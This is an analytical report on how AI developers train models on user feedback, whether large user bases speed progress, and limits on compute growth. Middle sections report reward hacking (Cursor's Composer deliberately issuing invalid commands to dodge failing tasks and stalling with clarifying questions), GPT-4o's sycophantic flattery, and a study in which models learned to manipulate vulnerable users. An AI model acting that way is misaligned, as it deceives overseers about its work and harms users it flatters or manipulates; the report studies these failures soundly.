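Programmers react more concretely, by using the code or not. Cursor's code editor has a model called Tab that predicts the programmer's next edit. The programmer can press the Tab key to accept the suggestion or keep typing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains how Cursor trains the model on these choices.

Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when to suggest nothing. In a simplified version of Cursor's method, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, then:

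average reward = 0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average and one with a 10% chance earns −0.15, while making no suggestion earns 0. The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A developer that wanted a threshold of 40% could set the rewards to 0.6 and −0.4. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

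The calculation behind each training update assumes that the suggestions came from the current version of the model. Suppose an old version offered to complete a line 90% of the time and to write a whole function 10% of the time, and an update changes the split to 50/50. The old records still contain nine reactions to lines for every reaction to a function. Reweighting them can correct the proportions, but it can't supply reactions to functions that only the updated model would write.

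Cursor therefore has to release each updated model and watch what users do with it. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, so each cycle spanned about 25 to 33 million requests, though many would have produced no suggestion.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but rejected fewer. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, for example, rejected suggestions would fall from 70 to about 49 for every 100 suggestions the old model made.

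That's an improvement for programmers, but the model could have achieved it just by learning when to hold back, without writing better code. Cursor also doesn't say whether the figures come from a randomised test.

### From suggestions to a coding agent

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains why Cursor wanted to train with real users as well as simulated tasks. Its reason is that a simulation can copy a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but the programmer is much harder to simulate.

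Cursor begins each training cycle with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current model. It turns the users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version to users. The cycle takes about five hours.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses took 10.3% less time. Cursor gives no margins of error and doesn't say how many cycles these gains took, so a new version every five hours may not be noticeably better than the last. Jackson and colleagues describe the signal from users as noisy and say that progress takes large batches of data.

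Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the agent had issued an invalid command. If success earns 1 and failure −1, an honest attempt at a task with a 30% chance of success earns −0.4 on average, while an invalid command earns 0. Composer began to issue invalid commands deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. A reward of zero for inaction is useful in Tab, where the model should often stay silent, but it let Composer avoid difficult tasks. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid commands as failures.

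Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The rate of editing fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users but also less likely to succeed, because people trying to finish their work won't tolerate it. This is plausible for code, where a bad edit soon gets in the way, but less convincing for conversation, where Meta's users gave more heart reactions to a model that had become less helpful by Meta's own measure.

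Speed also depends on how soon users respond. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor expects future agents to work alone for hours. It would then get fewer reactions, but each would be to a finished piece of work.

### Feedback from support staff at Airbnb

Some users of a model are employees who know the right answer. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of feedback from such employees at Airbnb, where a model suggests replies for customer-support staff. While helping real customers, forty staff members compared two suggested replies and recorded whether they would use the one they chose, which of the documents behind it were relevant, and what information was missing.

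Airbnb previously labelled exported conversations separately, and updating the models that way took three months. Its new method reduced this to weeks. Staff each labelled about 11 cases a day, so the trial's roughly 5,000 cases would have taken them about 12 working days.

The table compares models trained on the two kinds of label. The citation score measures how closely the documents the model cites match the ones that people chose.

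| | Before retraining | Separate labelling | Labelling during live work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Correctness | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |
| Citations | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |

The old kind of label had already produced 60% of the gain in helpfulness. The test cases also came from the new system, which probably favours the model trained on it. The shorter cycle may therefore be a bigger advantage than the better labels. Staff adopted the suggested replies 4.5% more often than before. That result comes from only 40 people over a short period, so it is weaker evidence than Meta's test.

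Stronger models gained less. Airbnb's data raised the helpfulness score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.37 to 0.64, but raised the score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model only from 0.63 to 0.64. A frontier model might gain even less from this kind of data, except where it lacks facts that only the company knows.

### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

Meta published a longer series of live tests on the AI characters people can talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the characters' underlying model, which began as Llama 3.1. Eight came after the public launch in July 2024, and Meta ran a seven-day A/B test comparing each with the model then in use.

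Meta measured how often people used the characters (breadth) and how much they used them if they used them at all (depth). Seven of the eight versions did better on both measures. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Depth can also rise because occasional users leave, but breadth rose too. Some of the improvement came from a new feature rather than from training on feedback. One version added the ability to make pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version.

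Users' reactions played a smaller part than the live setting suggests. Paid annotators' preferences were the main reward, and many of the conversations they judged came from users. Meta also trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, but used them only to help choose example answers for fine-tuning. Nie and colleagues judged these models unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, for several reasons:

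- People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, so the reward favours flattery and farewells.
- They seldom give one to a clarifying question, even when it leads to a better answer later.
- The balance of positive and negative ratings differs between topics such as romantic role-play and image-making, so a model can predict ratings from the topic alone.
- A rating may reflect satisfaction with an earlier answer.

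Paid preferences didn't prevent over-optimisation either. On users' conversations, the reward model scored the twelfth version above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65%. On internal conversations, it did so only 43.7% of the time. When the new version went live, breadth barely changed, depth fell by 2.9%, and the model used far more emojis. Meta's researchers then decided to keep the reward model's win rate below 65%. Later versions did better, but a single failure is weak evidence for setting the limit at exactly 65%.

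The series also shows how quickly training data becomes outdated. A reward model trained on labels up to late September 2024 predicted 72.5% of the annotators' choices in the September batch but only 57.2% in the October batch. After training on October's labels, it predicted 72.1% of the October choices.

In another live test, Meta trained two copies of one model, one with prompts from the latest version's conversations and the other with prompts from older versions' conversations. The copy with recent prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. *AIGQ* (2026) reports a similar result from the Chinese shopping site Taobao, where a model suggests searches to customers. In a ten-day A/B test, daily updates based on customers' clicks raised the click rate. Anthropic had already found in its 2022 experiment that fresh comparisons from crowdworkers were more useful than old ones, and these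 tests extend the finding to products with real users.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, which it finished releasing on 25 April 2025, shows how ratings can push a model towards flattery. The new version was what OpenAI calls sycophantic, praising users too much, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. With invented scores from 0 to 1, the effect is easy to see:

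| | Main reward | Predicted user rating | Total with 20% weight on ratings | Total with 40% weight on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Of the same two answers, the frank one scores higher overall when ratings count for 20% of the total, but the flattering one scores higher at 40%, even though the main reward still gives the frank one a higher score.

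Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the problem came from the ratings. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added newer data, and OpenAI thought each change might have contributed.

None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and the A/B test didn't catch the problem. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and the automated tests also looked good. Some of OpenAI's experienced testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users had reacted well.

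By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), published that week, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". According to the post, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a fault that a small trial missed reached a very large number of them within days.

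OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests looked good, and give more weight to its testers' judgment. It also planned to add a trial stage for volunteer users and to revise how it used feedback so that users' long-term satisfaction counted heavily. These checks should make releases safer, but some take time, which limits how quickly a developer can turn users' reactions into the next update.

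An average rating can also hide harm to a few people. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest. Good average ratings in an A/B test therefore can't rule out this kind of manipulation, although an experiment with simulated users doesn't show how common it would be in a real product.

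### Whether the gains extend beyond the product

A well-run A/B test establishes cause and effect for the reaction it measures in the product where the company runs it. More hearts or accepted suggestions may make a product more pleasant and profitable, but they don't show that the model can solve harder problems. That requires a separate test of those abilities, which few of these trials include.

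Meta's published results for its characters suggest the opposite. The table compares the seventh version with the ordinary Llama model of the same size.

| | Llama, 70 billion parameters | Seventh character model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 83.6 | 79.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 68.0 | 50.5 |
| Short programming tasks (MBPP) | 86.0 | 66.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 46.7 | 39.3 |

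The seventh version came before the public launch, so users' reactions can't explain much of these losses. Training for engaging conversation is the more likely cause. Meta wasn't trying to improve these scores, and a company that included more mathematics and code in training could presumably avoid much of the loss. The model's later success with users doesn't show whether it recovered these abilities.

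Cursor's agent is closer to frontier work, but much of its ability came from sources other than users' reactions. Composer 2 and 2.5 build on Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor attributes the new version's improvement to more training, more complex RL environments and new learning methods. User feedback may have helped too, but the only live gains Cursor has reported for Composer are the 2 to 3% changes in users' behaviour and the faster responses.

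## Whether a larger user base makes a developer faster

The data flywheel is the claimed loop in which more users give a developer more data, the data makes its model better, and the better model attracts more users. If the loop is strong, the developer with the most users should pull away from the rest. For that to happen, four things have to be true:

- more users give the developer more data that it can use;
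- the extra data makes the model better;
- people notice the improvement and come to the product because of it;
- rivals can't get the same improvement some other way.

Live trials at Meta and Cursor found that training on users' reactions can improve a product, as measured mostly by the product's own metrics. The trials didn't test whether a company with ten times as many users would gain much more.

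### What economic theory predicts

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, modelled an incumbent and an entrant that both learn from their customers. Each firm's product has a value to a customer of:

value = s + f(N)

Here s is the product's value without any customer data, N is how much the firm has sold in the past, and f is what it has learned from those sales, which raises the product's value up to a ceiling. In every period the firms set prices, and all customers buy from whichever firm offers the better deal.

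Suppose the incumbent's product is worth $15 a month and more user data can't improve it. The entrant's product is worth $12 now but would be worth $17 after a month of serving customers, and both cost the same to supply. The entrant has to sell at $3 below cost for the first month. After that, it can charge almost $2 above cost and keep its customers, so it recovers its loss in about two months. If its product could never be worth more than $14, the entrant could never win. In this model, the incumbent's protection depends on how much each firm can eventually gain from data, and a head start in collecting it may not be enough.

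The model also supports the flywheel in one respect, because a firm that pools what it learns from all its customers and wins one period is then in a position to win every later one. ChatGPT has kept more users than any rival chatbot. But the developer in first place on the ECI has changed many times since 2024, which suggests that new training methods and larger runs have changed s more than user data has changed f.

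Some learning helps only the customer it came from. A chatbot that remembers a user's projects becomes more useful to her and harder to leave, but her stored history doesn't help new customers or help the developer build its next model. Hagiu and Wright find that this kind of learning, combined with learning that also helps other customers, can create a true network effect, where people want to choose whatever they expect others to choose. Even then, they argue in *Data-enabled learning*, network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary ones, such as a telephone network's.

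### How quickly the returns shrink

If a model's errors were proportional to n^(−0.1), where n is the amount of user data, ten times the data would reduce errors by only about 21%, since 10^(−0.1) is about 0.79.

| Data, compared with a rival's | Errors, compared with the rival's |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 93% |
| 10 times | 79% |
| 100 times | 63% |
| 1,000 times | 50% |

A rival with a tenth of the data could close the gap with any method that cuts its errors by 21%. That figure depends heavily on the exponent, which is invented. At −0.3, ten times the data would halve the errors, which would be much harder to match.

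A smaller company may also have enough user data for the methods developers have described. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users sent ten messages a week and rated 0.1% of the replies, the rate at which Meta's users gave hearts, OpenAI would receive 12 million ratings a week. A product with a hundredth of the users would receive 120,000 a week, more than the 100,000 hearts in Meta's training set.

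A large user base matters more when the data has to be fresh. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of its Tab model and collect user reactions for the next update. With a hundredth of the traffic, collecting as many reactions could take about a week. More users also make small improvements easier to detect, because halving the margin of error in an A/B test takes about four times as many people.

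### What search engines gained from more data

Search engines have learned from their users for much longer than chatbots have, and economists have measured how much this improves results. For *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) worked with Cliqz, a small German search engine that has since closed. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and answered the same queries using different amounts of its past click data, from 0.1% to 100%. People then rated a sample of the results without knowing which engine or how much data had produced them.

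For popular queries, quality stopped improving once Cliqz used about 20% of its data, and its results were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, quality was much lower and was still improving when Cliqz used all of its data. Rare queries made up 74% of the traffic, so they accounted for most of the difference between Cliqz and its larger rivals.

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) studied Bing, which is far larger than Cliqz. The researchers followed 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing and measured how often users clicked the top result as searches accumulated. Each doubling of searches raised the click rate by about the same amount. If that pattern held, access to Google's data would raise Bing's click rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work speculative because it rests on strong assumptions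 and extends a pattern from new queries to common ones.

Older studies cited in the same paper found gains of a similar size. A study by He and colleagues (2017) found that going from 300 to 1,900 searches for a query raised the click rate by about 2 percentage points. Schaefer and Sapi (2023), using data from Yahoo, found a rise of 3 to 5 points between the first search and the 5,000th.

The results for Cliqz and Bing are compatible because a very small search engine lacks data on most of what people ask, while Bing already has a good deal of it. A lack of user data may therefore be a serious obstacle for a newcomer, even though the leader's extra data may give it only a small advantage over an established rival.

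Allcott and colleagues also tested whether better results attract users. They secretly reversed the order of Bing's results for some of the people they had paid to try it. Bing's share in this group fell by 3.4 points, too little to rule out chance, although the true loss could have been as large as 9 points. Experience of the product mattered more. When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine, 1.2% switched to Bing. Of those who took $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 33% chose to stay with it. In the researchers' simulation, giving Bing all of Google's click data left Google's market share unchanged at 88.9%.

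Search engines are an imperfect guide to how much user data helps language model developers. A search engine can use a click fairly directly to decide what to show the next person who types the same words, but a chatbot seldom gets the same long request twice. A chatbot can also often answer a rare question from what it learned in pre-training, without any record of earlier users asking it. Search engines have no good substitute for click records, whereas chatbot developers can pay experts or build automatic checks. These differences make user data less important for language models than for search. But a record of someone working with an agent for three hours contains far more information than a click, and click studies can't show what a developer could learn from it.

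### How much user data developers may use

Developers can't train on everything their users type. The table lists the main rules at four companies as of the end of 2025, though the companies change their terms often.

| | Consumers' chats | How consumers can stop it | Business customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains on them by default | A switch in ChatGPT's settings | No training by default on data from business plans or the API |
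| Anthropic | Asks users to choose, with the switch already set to "on" | A switch in Claude's privacy settings | No training by default under its commercial terms |
| Google | Trains on adults' Gemini chats by default | Turning off the activity setting or using temporary chats | No training without permission on Workspace data, and none on data from the paid API |
| Meta | Trains on conversations with its assistant | An objection form in Europe, with no general equivalent in the United States | A promise not to train on data from its Llama API |

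(An API lets a customer's own software send requests to the model.) Defaults matter because many people never change them. But the rules also make the number of users, or the amount they pay, a poor guide to how much training data a company gets. Much of the long, difficult professional work happens in businesses, and developers mostly can't train on their data. A developer that earns most of its money from companies could have heavy use and relatively little to train on.

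### Users and capability compared

OpenAI has the largest user base, but Anthropic has taken the lead several times with far fewer users, beginning with Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. This suggests that having the most users does not give a developer a decisive advantage. Anthropic said at the launch of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it had not trained its generative models on any data submitted by customers or users. A developer could therefore reach the top of the ECI without training on user data, at least in 2024.

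OpenAI's record doesn't clearly show that more users speed up development either. ChatGPT's weekly users more than doubled between April 2025 and 2026, yet OpenAI's best ECI score rose less in the year to August 2026 than in the year before, even with GPT-6 Astra included. The earlier year included the arrival of reasoning models, so this comparison can't rule out a benefit from the extra users, but it makes a large benefit less plausible.

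More than three billion people use Meta's apps every day, yet its Muse Spark model trailed the leading model when it came out.

One reason may be that most of what people do on Facebook or Instagram produces the wrong kind of data. Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, give the example of x.ai, a start-up (unrelated to Elon Musk's xAI) whose software arranged meetings by email. Its founder wasn't worried about Google's enormous store of emails and calendars, because none of it recorded how people respond when an automated agent negotiates with them. Similarly, posts and likes contain little information about how to finish a programming task.

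These comparisons cover only a handful of companies, which also differ in money, staff and strategy. They show that having the most users doesn't guarantee the best model, but they can't rule out a modest advantage from a larger user base.

### How followers keep up

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer another test because many of them have far fewer users than ChatGPT. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the ECI. The frontier usually advances 14 points a year, at which rate 8 points would take nearly seven months, so the four-month figure may understate the lag a little. Either way, any advantage closed developers get from their users hasn't kept open-weight developers more than several months behind.

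Followers can also match an earlier model with less computing power. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scores 149.7, about the same as GPT-5 did eight months earlier. By Epoch AI's estimates, it used about a seventh of GPT-5's training compute, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

Distillation, which means training on another model's answers, is one way for a developer with fewer users to catch up. If the leader has used millions of complaints to learn when a short answer is better than a long one, its model's answers will reflect that lesson. A follower that trains on those answers can copy the result without seeing the complaints. Hagiu and Wright argue more generally that data gives little lasting protection when rivals can observe the improvements it leads to.

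Klein and colleagues describe an experiment in China in which Lei, Chen and Sen studied a smaller search engine that drew on data from the market leader. When they cut off that data, the click rate on the smaller engine's search suggestions fell by 4.6%. The smaller engine was getting a real but not huge benefit from the leader's users.

A leading developer can limit distillation by hiding its model's reasoning, banning accounts that send suspicious numbers of prompts, or keeping its best model private. A follower that only copies also has to wait for a model to copy, so distillation better explains how companies stay close to the leader than how they take the lead.

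Developers that trail the leader can buy data. *Rethinking Competition Regulation in Generative AI* (2025), a Mercatus Center working paper, argues that open and commercial datasets are plentiful enough that access to data is not a barrier to entering the market. Trailing developers can also use published methods instead of rediscovering them. DeepSeek described in detail how it trained R1, and Cursor has explained how it trains on users' choices.

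Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, takes the opposite view, using Google's search monopoly as a case study. She argues that market power comes less from owning a dataset than from controlling how new data is produced and who can get it. This is a fair objection to the Mercatus argument, because a dataset bought once goes out of date, while a popular product supplies new user reactions every day. But it concerns market power, and a company can dominate a market without having the most capable model. The short lag of open-weight models is more relevant to progress at the frontier.

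Past advantages in user data have also disappeared when general methods improved. Speech-recognition software once had to learn each speaker's voice, which favoured established products such as Nuance's Dragon. Hagiu and Wright describe how systems trained in advance on large databases then made most of that individual training unnecessary, so many companies could offer good products. Pre-trained language models may have similarly reduced the value of older chatbots' data.

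### Users also bring money

A popular company could improve faster even if it never trained on its users' conversations, so a close match between user numbers and capability wouldn't show that user data caused the progress. Users pay for subscriptions, and a large audience helps a company raise money from investors. The company can spend that money on chips, researchers and data from experts. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) lists computing power, data and talent as the key inputs to frontier language models.

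Better models also attract more users. ChatGPT's early lead in capability helped it gain users, so a comparison made in 2023 would have found the most users and the best model at the same company even if user data had not helped improve the model.

Serving users also costs money and uses chips that a developer could use for training. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* puts Cursor's gross margin at about −20%, so it spent roughly $1.20 on serving customers for every dollar they paid. For a company in that position, adding users reduces the money available for training unless investors cover the loss.

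To isolate the value of user data, researchers would need to compare two developers with the same chips, staff and methods but different amounts of that data. A large developer could approximate this comparison internally by training copies of a model on 1%, 10% and 100% of its usable conversations and testing them on hard tasks outside the product.

### Where user data is likely to matter most

A larger user base is most likely to speed up development by exposing rare failures. Suppose a fault appears once in a million conversations. A team that tests a model with 10,000 conversations will probably miss it. A product with a million conversations a week will produce about one case a week, and one with 1.2 billion about 1,200. The larger company can find the pattern sooner if users complain or an automatic monitor flags the cases. It can then pay experts to write tasks that target the fault,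 so even a few hundred reports may be very valuable.

Rare failures can also matter more to customers than average quality. Hagiu and Wright use driver-assistance systems as an example. Going from 90% to 99% accuracy may take far more data than reaching 90% did, but it is worth much more when errors can kill people. An agent that works unsupervised on a company's accounts is a similar case, though less dangerous. If errors fall as n^(−0.1), as in the earlier illustration, cutting them to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data. A developer could not rely on ordinary volume alone and would have to choose its examples carefully or find a better method.

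Real users also bring long, untidy tasks that are hard to invent. A programmer may change her mind halfway through, give the agent an outdated instruction file, or discover on the second day that the first day's design doesn't work. Experts can write tasks like this, but they are expensive and may not think of the same complications.

Coding agents combine these advantages with results that a program can partly check. The signals include whether the code runs, whether its tests pass, and whether the programmer keeps the change. They are less affected by politeness than a thumbs-up and less dependent on one person's taste than a complaint about tone. Code can still pass weak tests, and programmers can accept bad changes without reading them. But if user data does speed up a frontier developer, the effect should appear first in coding.

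### Why SpaceX bought Cursor

SpaceX, which merged with Musk's AI company xAI in 2026, made an expensive bet on coding. In April it obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, and it used that right two trading days after its stock-market debut, paying in its own shares. Several explanations are in circulation:

- Techzine's *SpaceX acquires Cursor for $60 billion* says the deal should give xAI a stronger position in the coding market and give Cursor more computing power.
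- The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic* adds that xAI needed talent, after losing dozens of engineers and staff who worked on training data.
- Sacra says xAI needed Cursor's huge record of programmers' edits and completions to build a competitive coding model.

Sacra's explanation is the closest to a flywheel, but it is an analyst's interpretation of the deal. The price doesn't show how much SpaceX valued the user data, because it was also buying a product, its staff and a business with about $4 billion in annualised revenue (Sacra says it paid 15 times that revenue). Cursor's user data also doesn't necessarily all become training data, since customers can use a privacy mode that keeps their code out of training.

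The deal suggests that chips weren't what xAI lacked most. In the weeks before the purchase, SpaceX agreed to lease computing capacity to Anthropic and Google for about $26 billion a year, according to Techzine. A company that rents so much capacity to the rivals it wants to catch is presumably short of something else, such as data, skilled staff or paying customers.

Cursor, by contrast, received millions of reactions from programmers every day but said that a shortage of computing power limited the training of its own models. Its users' data could improve a coding agent, but Cursor still needed Moonshot's pre-trained model to start from and another company's chips to make much more progress.

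## Whether compute, text and expert labour can keep growing

Cursor could get more computing power by joining a richer company, but the industry as a whole has to build it. In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing about 4x a year until 2030. That is faster than mobile phone adoption, which grew 2x a year in its fastest period, 1980 to 1987. Epoch AI considered four possible constraints: power, chip manufacturing, data, and latency (the delays in passing information around a very large system). It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030.

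That forecast is roughly on course. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about 5x a year since 2020. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take a further 400-fold increase. That would happen in late 2029 if compute grew 4x a year, around the end of 2030 at 3x, and in early 2032 at 2.5x.

The resources that training runs depend on are growing more slowly than the runs themselves. The table uses figures from Epoch AI, with doubling times converted to yearly rates.

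| | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier models | 5x |
| OpenAI's total computing power, 2024 and 2025 | 4x |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3x |
| New AI computing capacity worldwide | 2.5x |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3x |
| Capital spending of five large cloud companies | 1.7x |
| The same companies' operating cash flow | 1.2x |

Training compute can outgrow the rest for a while, partly because newer chips do more per watt and per dollar. Leading developers can also take a larger share of the world's chips, and cloud companies can spend a larger share of their cash, though these shares, at least, can't rise forever.

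### Chips, power and memory

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If they start at 20% and their compute grows 4x a year while the world total grows 3x, they will use about 80% of the total within five years. If the world total grows only 2.5x a year, in line with recent additions, they will need every chip in the world in about three and a half years.

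Serving customers also uses chips that could otherwise be used for training. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply, and that the hourly price of a chip rose about 30% in early 2026. Better efficiency has offset some of the shortage. Over a year, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6x while computing capacity grew 2.6x.

The largest training runs also benefit from having many chips in one place. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* names SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest site. In a list from June 2026, Epoch AI expected it to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips in July. No other site on the list was expected to exceed that until October 2027. Meta's Hyperion was due to reach 3.7 million in January 2028. If capacity instead grew from 1.1 million at the recent rate, doubling every seven months, it would reach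 about 6.5 million by then.

This may be an early sign of a slowdown, but the list is incomplete. Even after Epoch AI added more sites, it covered only about 44% of the world's AI compute by September 2026.

Power and construction are already causing delays. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025 and expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity has to grow about 2.5x a year. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, rather than the expected $50 billion, because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late, according to UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026).

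Memory is another possible bottleneck. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that memory accounted for nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components. Three companies supply most of the world's memory of this kind. *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) cites the investment bank Jefferies as saying that tight supply lets them raise prices. High prices reduce how much compute each dollar buys, but they don't show how many more chips the industry could make with plentiful memory.

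### Money

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year. Epoch AI expected the combined capital spending of these four companies and Oracle to overtake their operating cash flow at around that time.

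Companies can borrow the difference. The same five companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Bank of America estimates that large cloud companies could spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their own cash flow would cover.

It is less clear how long lenders will keep financing this. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the first limit, using Anthropic as a test case. Lenders committed nearly $50 billion to chips and data centres for a programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Broadcom, the supplier, promised to cover part of any loss on most of the chip loans. The largest group of loans with this backing pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without it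 pays 8.5%.

The Information presents the opposite view, that capital is the main bottleneck. Nvidia's chief executive estimates that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion, and McKinsey projects demand of 156 gigawatts by 2030. The executives on The Information's panel came from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which are much smaller than Google or Amazon. Both views could be right if a leading developer with a rich supplier can borrow easily and a smaller cloud company can't. The Anthropic loans are too new to show what lenders would do after a default.

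Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows that analysts expect hyperscalers' capital spending to rise from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stay near that level until 2030. If all of it bought computing equipment, none of the equipment wore out, and each dollar bought 30% more compute every year, the total stock of compute would grow 2.2x in 2026, 2x in 2027 and only 1.5x in 2029. The same method gives 2x for 2025, but AI compute actually tripled that year, partly because companies were moving more of their spending into AI. The size of the slowdown is therefore uncertain, but growth would clearly slow if spending levelled off.

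However, analysts' recent forecasts have been too low. Their forecast for spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Alphabet expects to spend significantly more in 2027, while Oracle expects its spending to fall in its 2029 financial year.

Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, concluded that scaling was likely to continue through 2030. But in May 2026 Epoch AI argued that once leading developers had used up the spare capacity, 4x annual growth in compute would require capital spending to more than double each year, which would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Most likely, late deliveries of buildings, power and chips will cause delays first, and money will become the tighter limit towards the end of the decade.

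### How much a compute slowdown would matter

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled the effect on METR's time horizon. They used two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, A is software efficiency, C is training compute and E is the compute a developer uses for experiments. In the first equation, the horizon depends on effective compute. In the second, more experiments speed up software progress, but ideas may get harder to find as software improves. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

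Whitfill and his co-authors also assume that training and experiments take fixed shares of a developer's compute. Both compute and the time horizon had grown at steady rates since 2019, which in this model means that:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Growth here is on a log scale, and γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute. With their values of about 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, the horizon doubles about every seven months if compute grows 4x a year, and about every 14 months if compute grows only 2x a year.

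The forecasting model bases future compute on OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth continues at close to the past rate until about 2028 and then slows. It predicts that AI will complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as it would if the old trend continued. At an 80% success rate, the delay is longer, at seven years, because the 80% horizon starts shorter, so more of its growth falls in the slow period.

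As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both, although the gains levelled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute. If this levelling off is real, the delays would be longer. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, and halving compute growth still reduces horizon growth by about 45%.

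The dates already look too late. METR's November 2026 update reportedly put the newest models' time horizon at about a working week. A month of work is about two doublings away, which would take eight months at the recent rate and 16 months at half that rate. A later slowdown would therefore delay longer tasks more than month-long ones.

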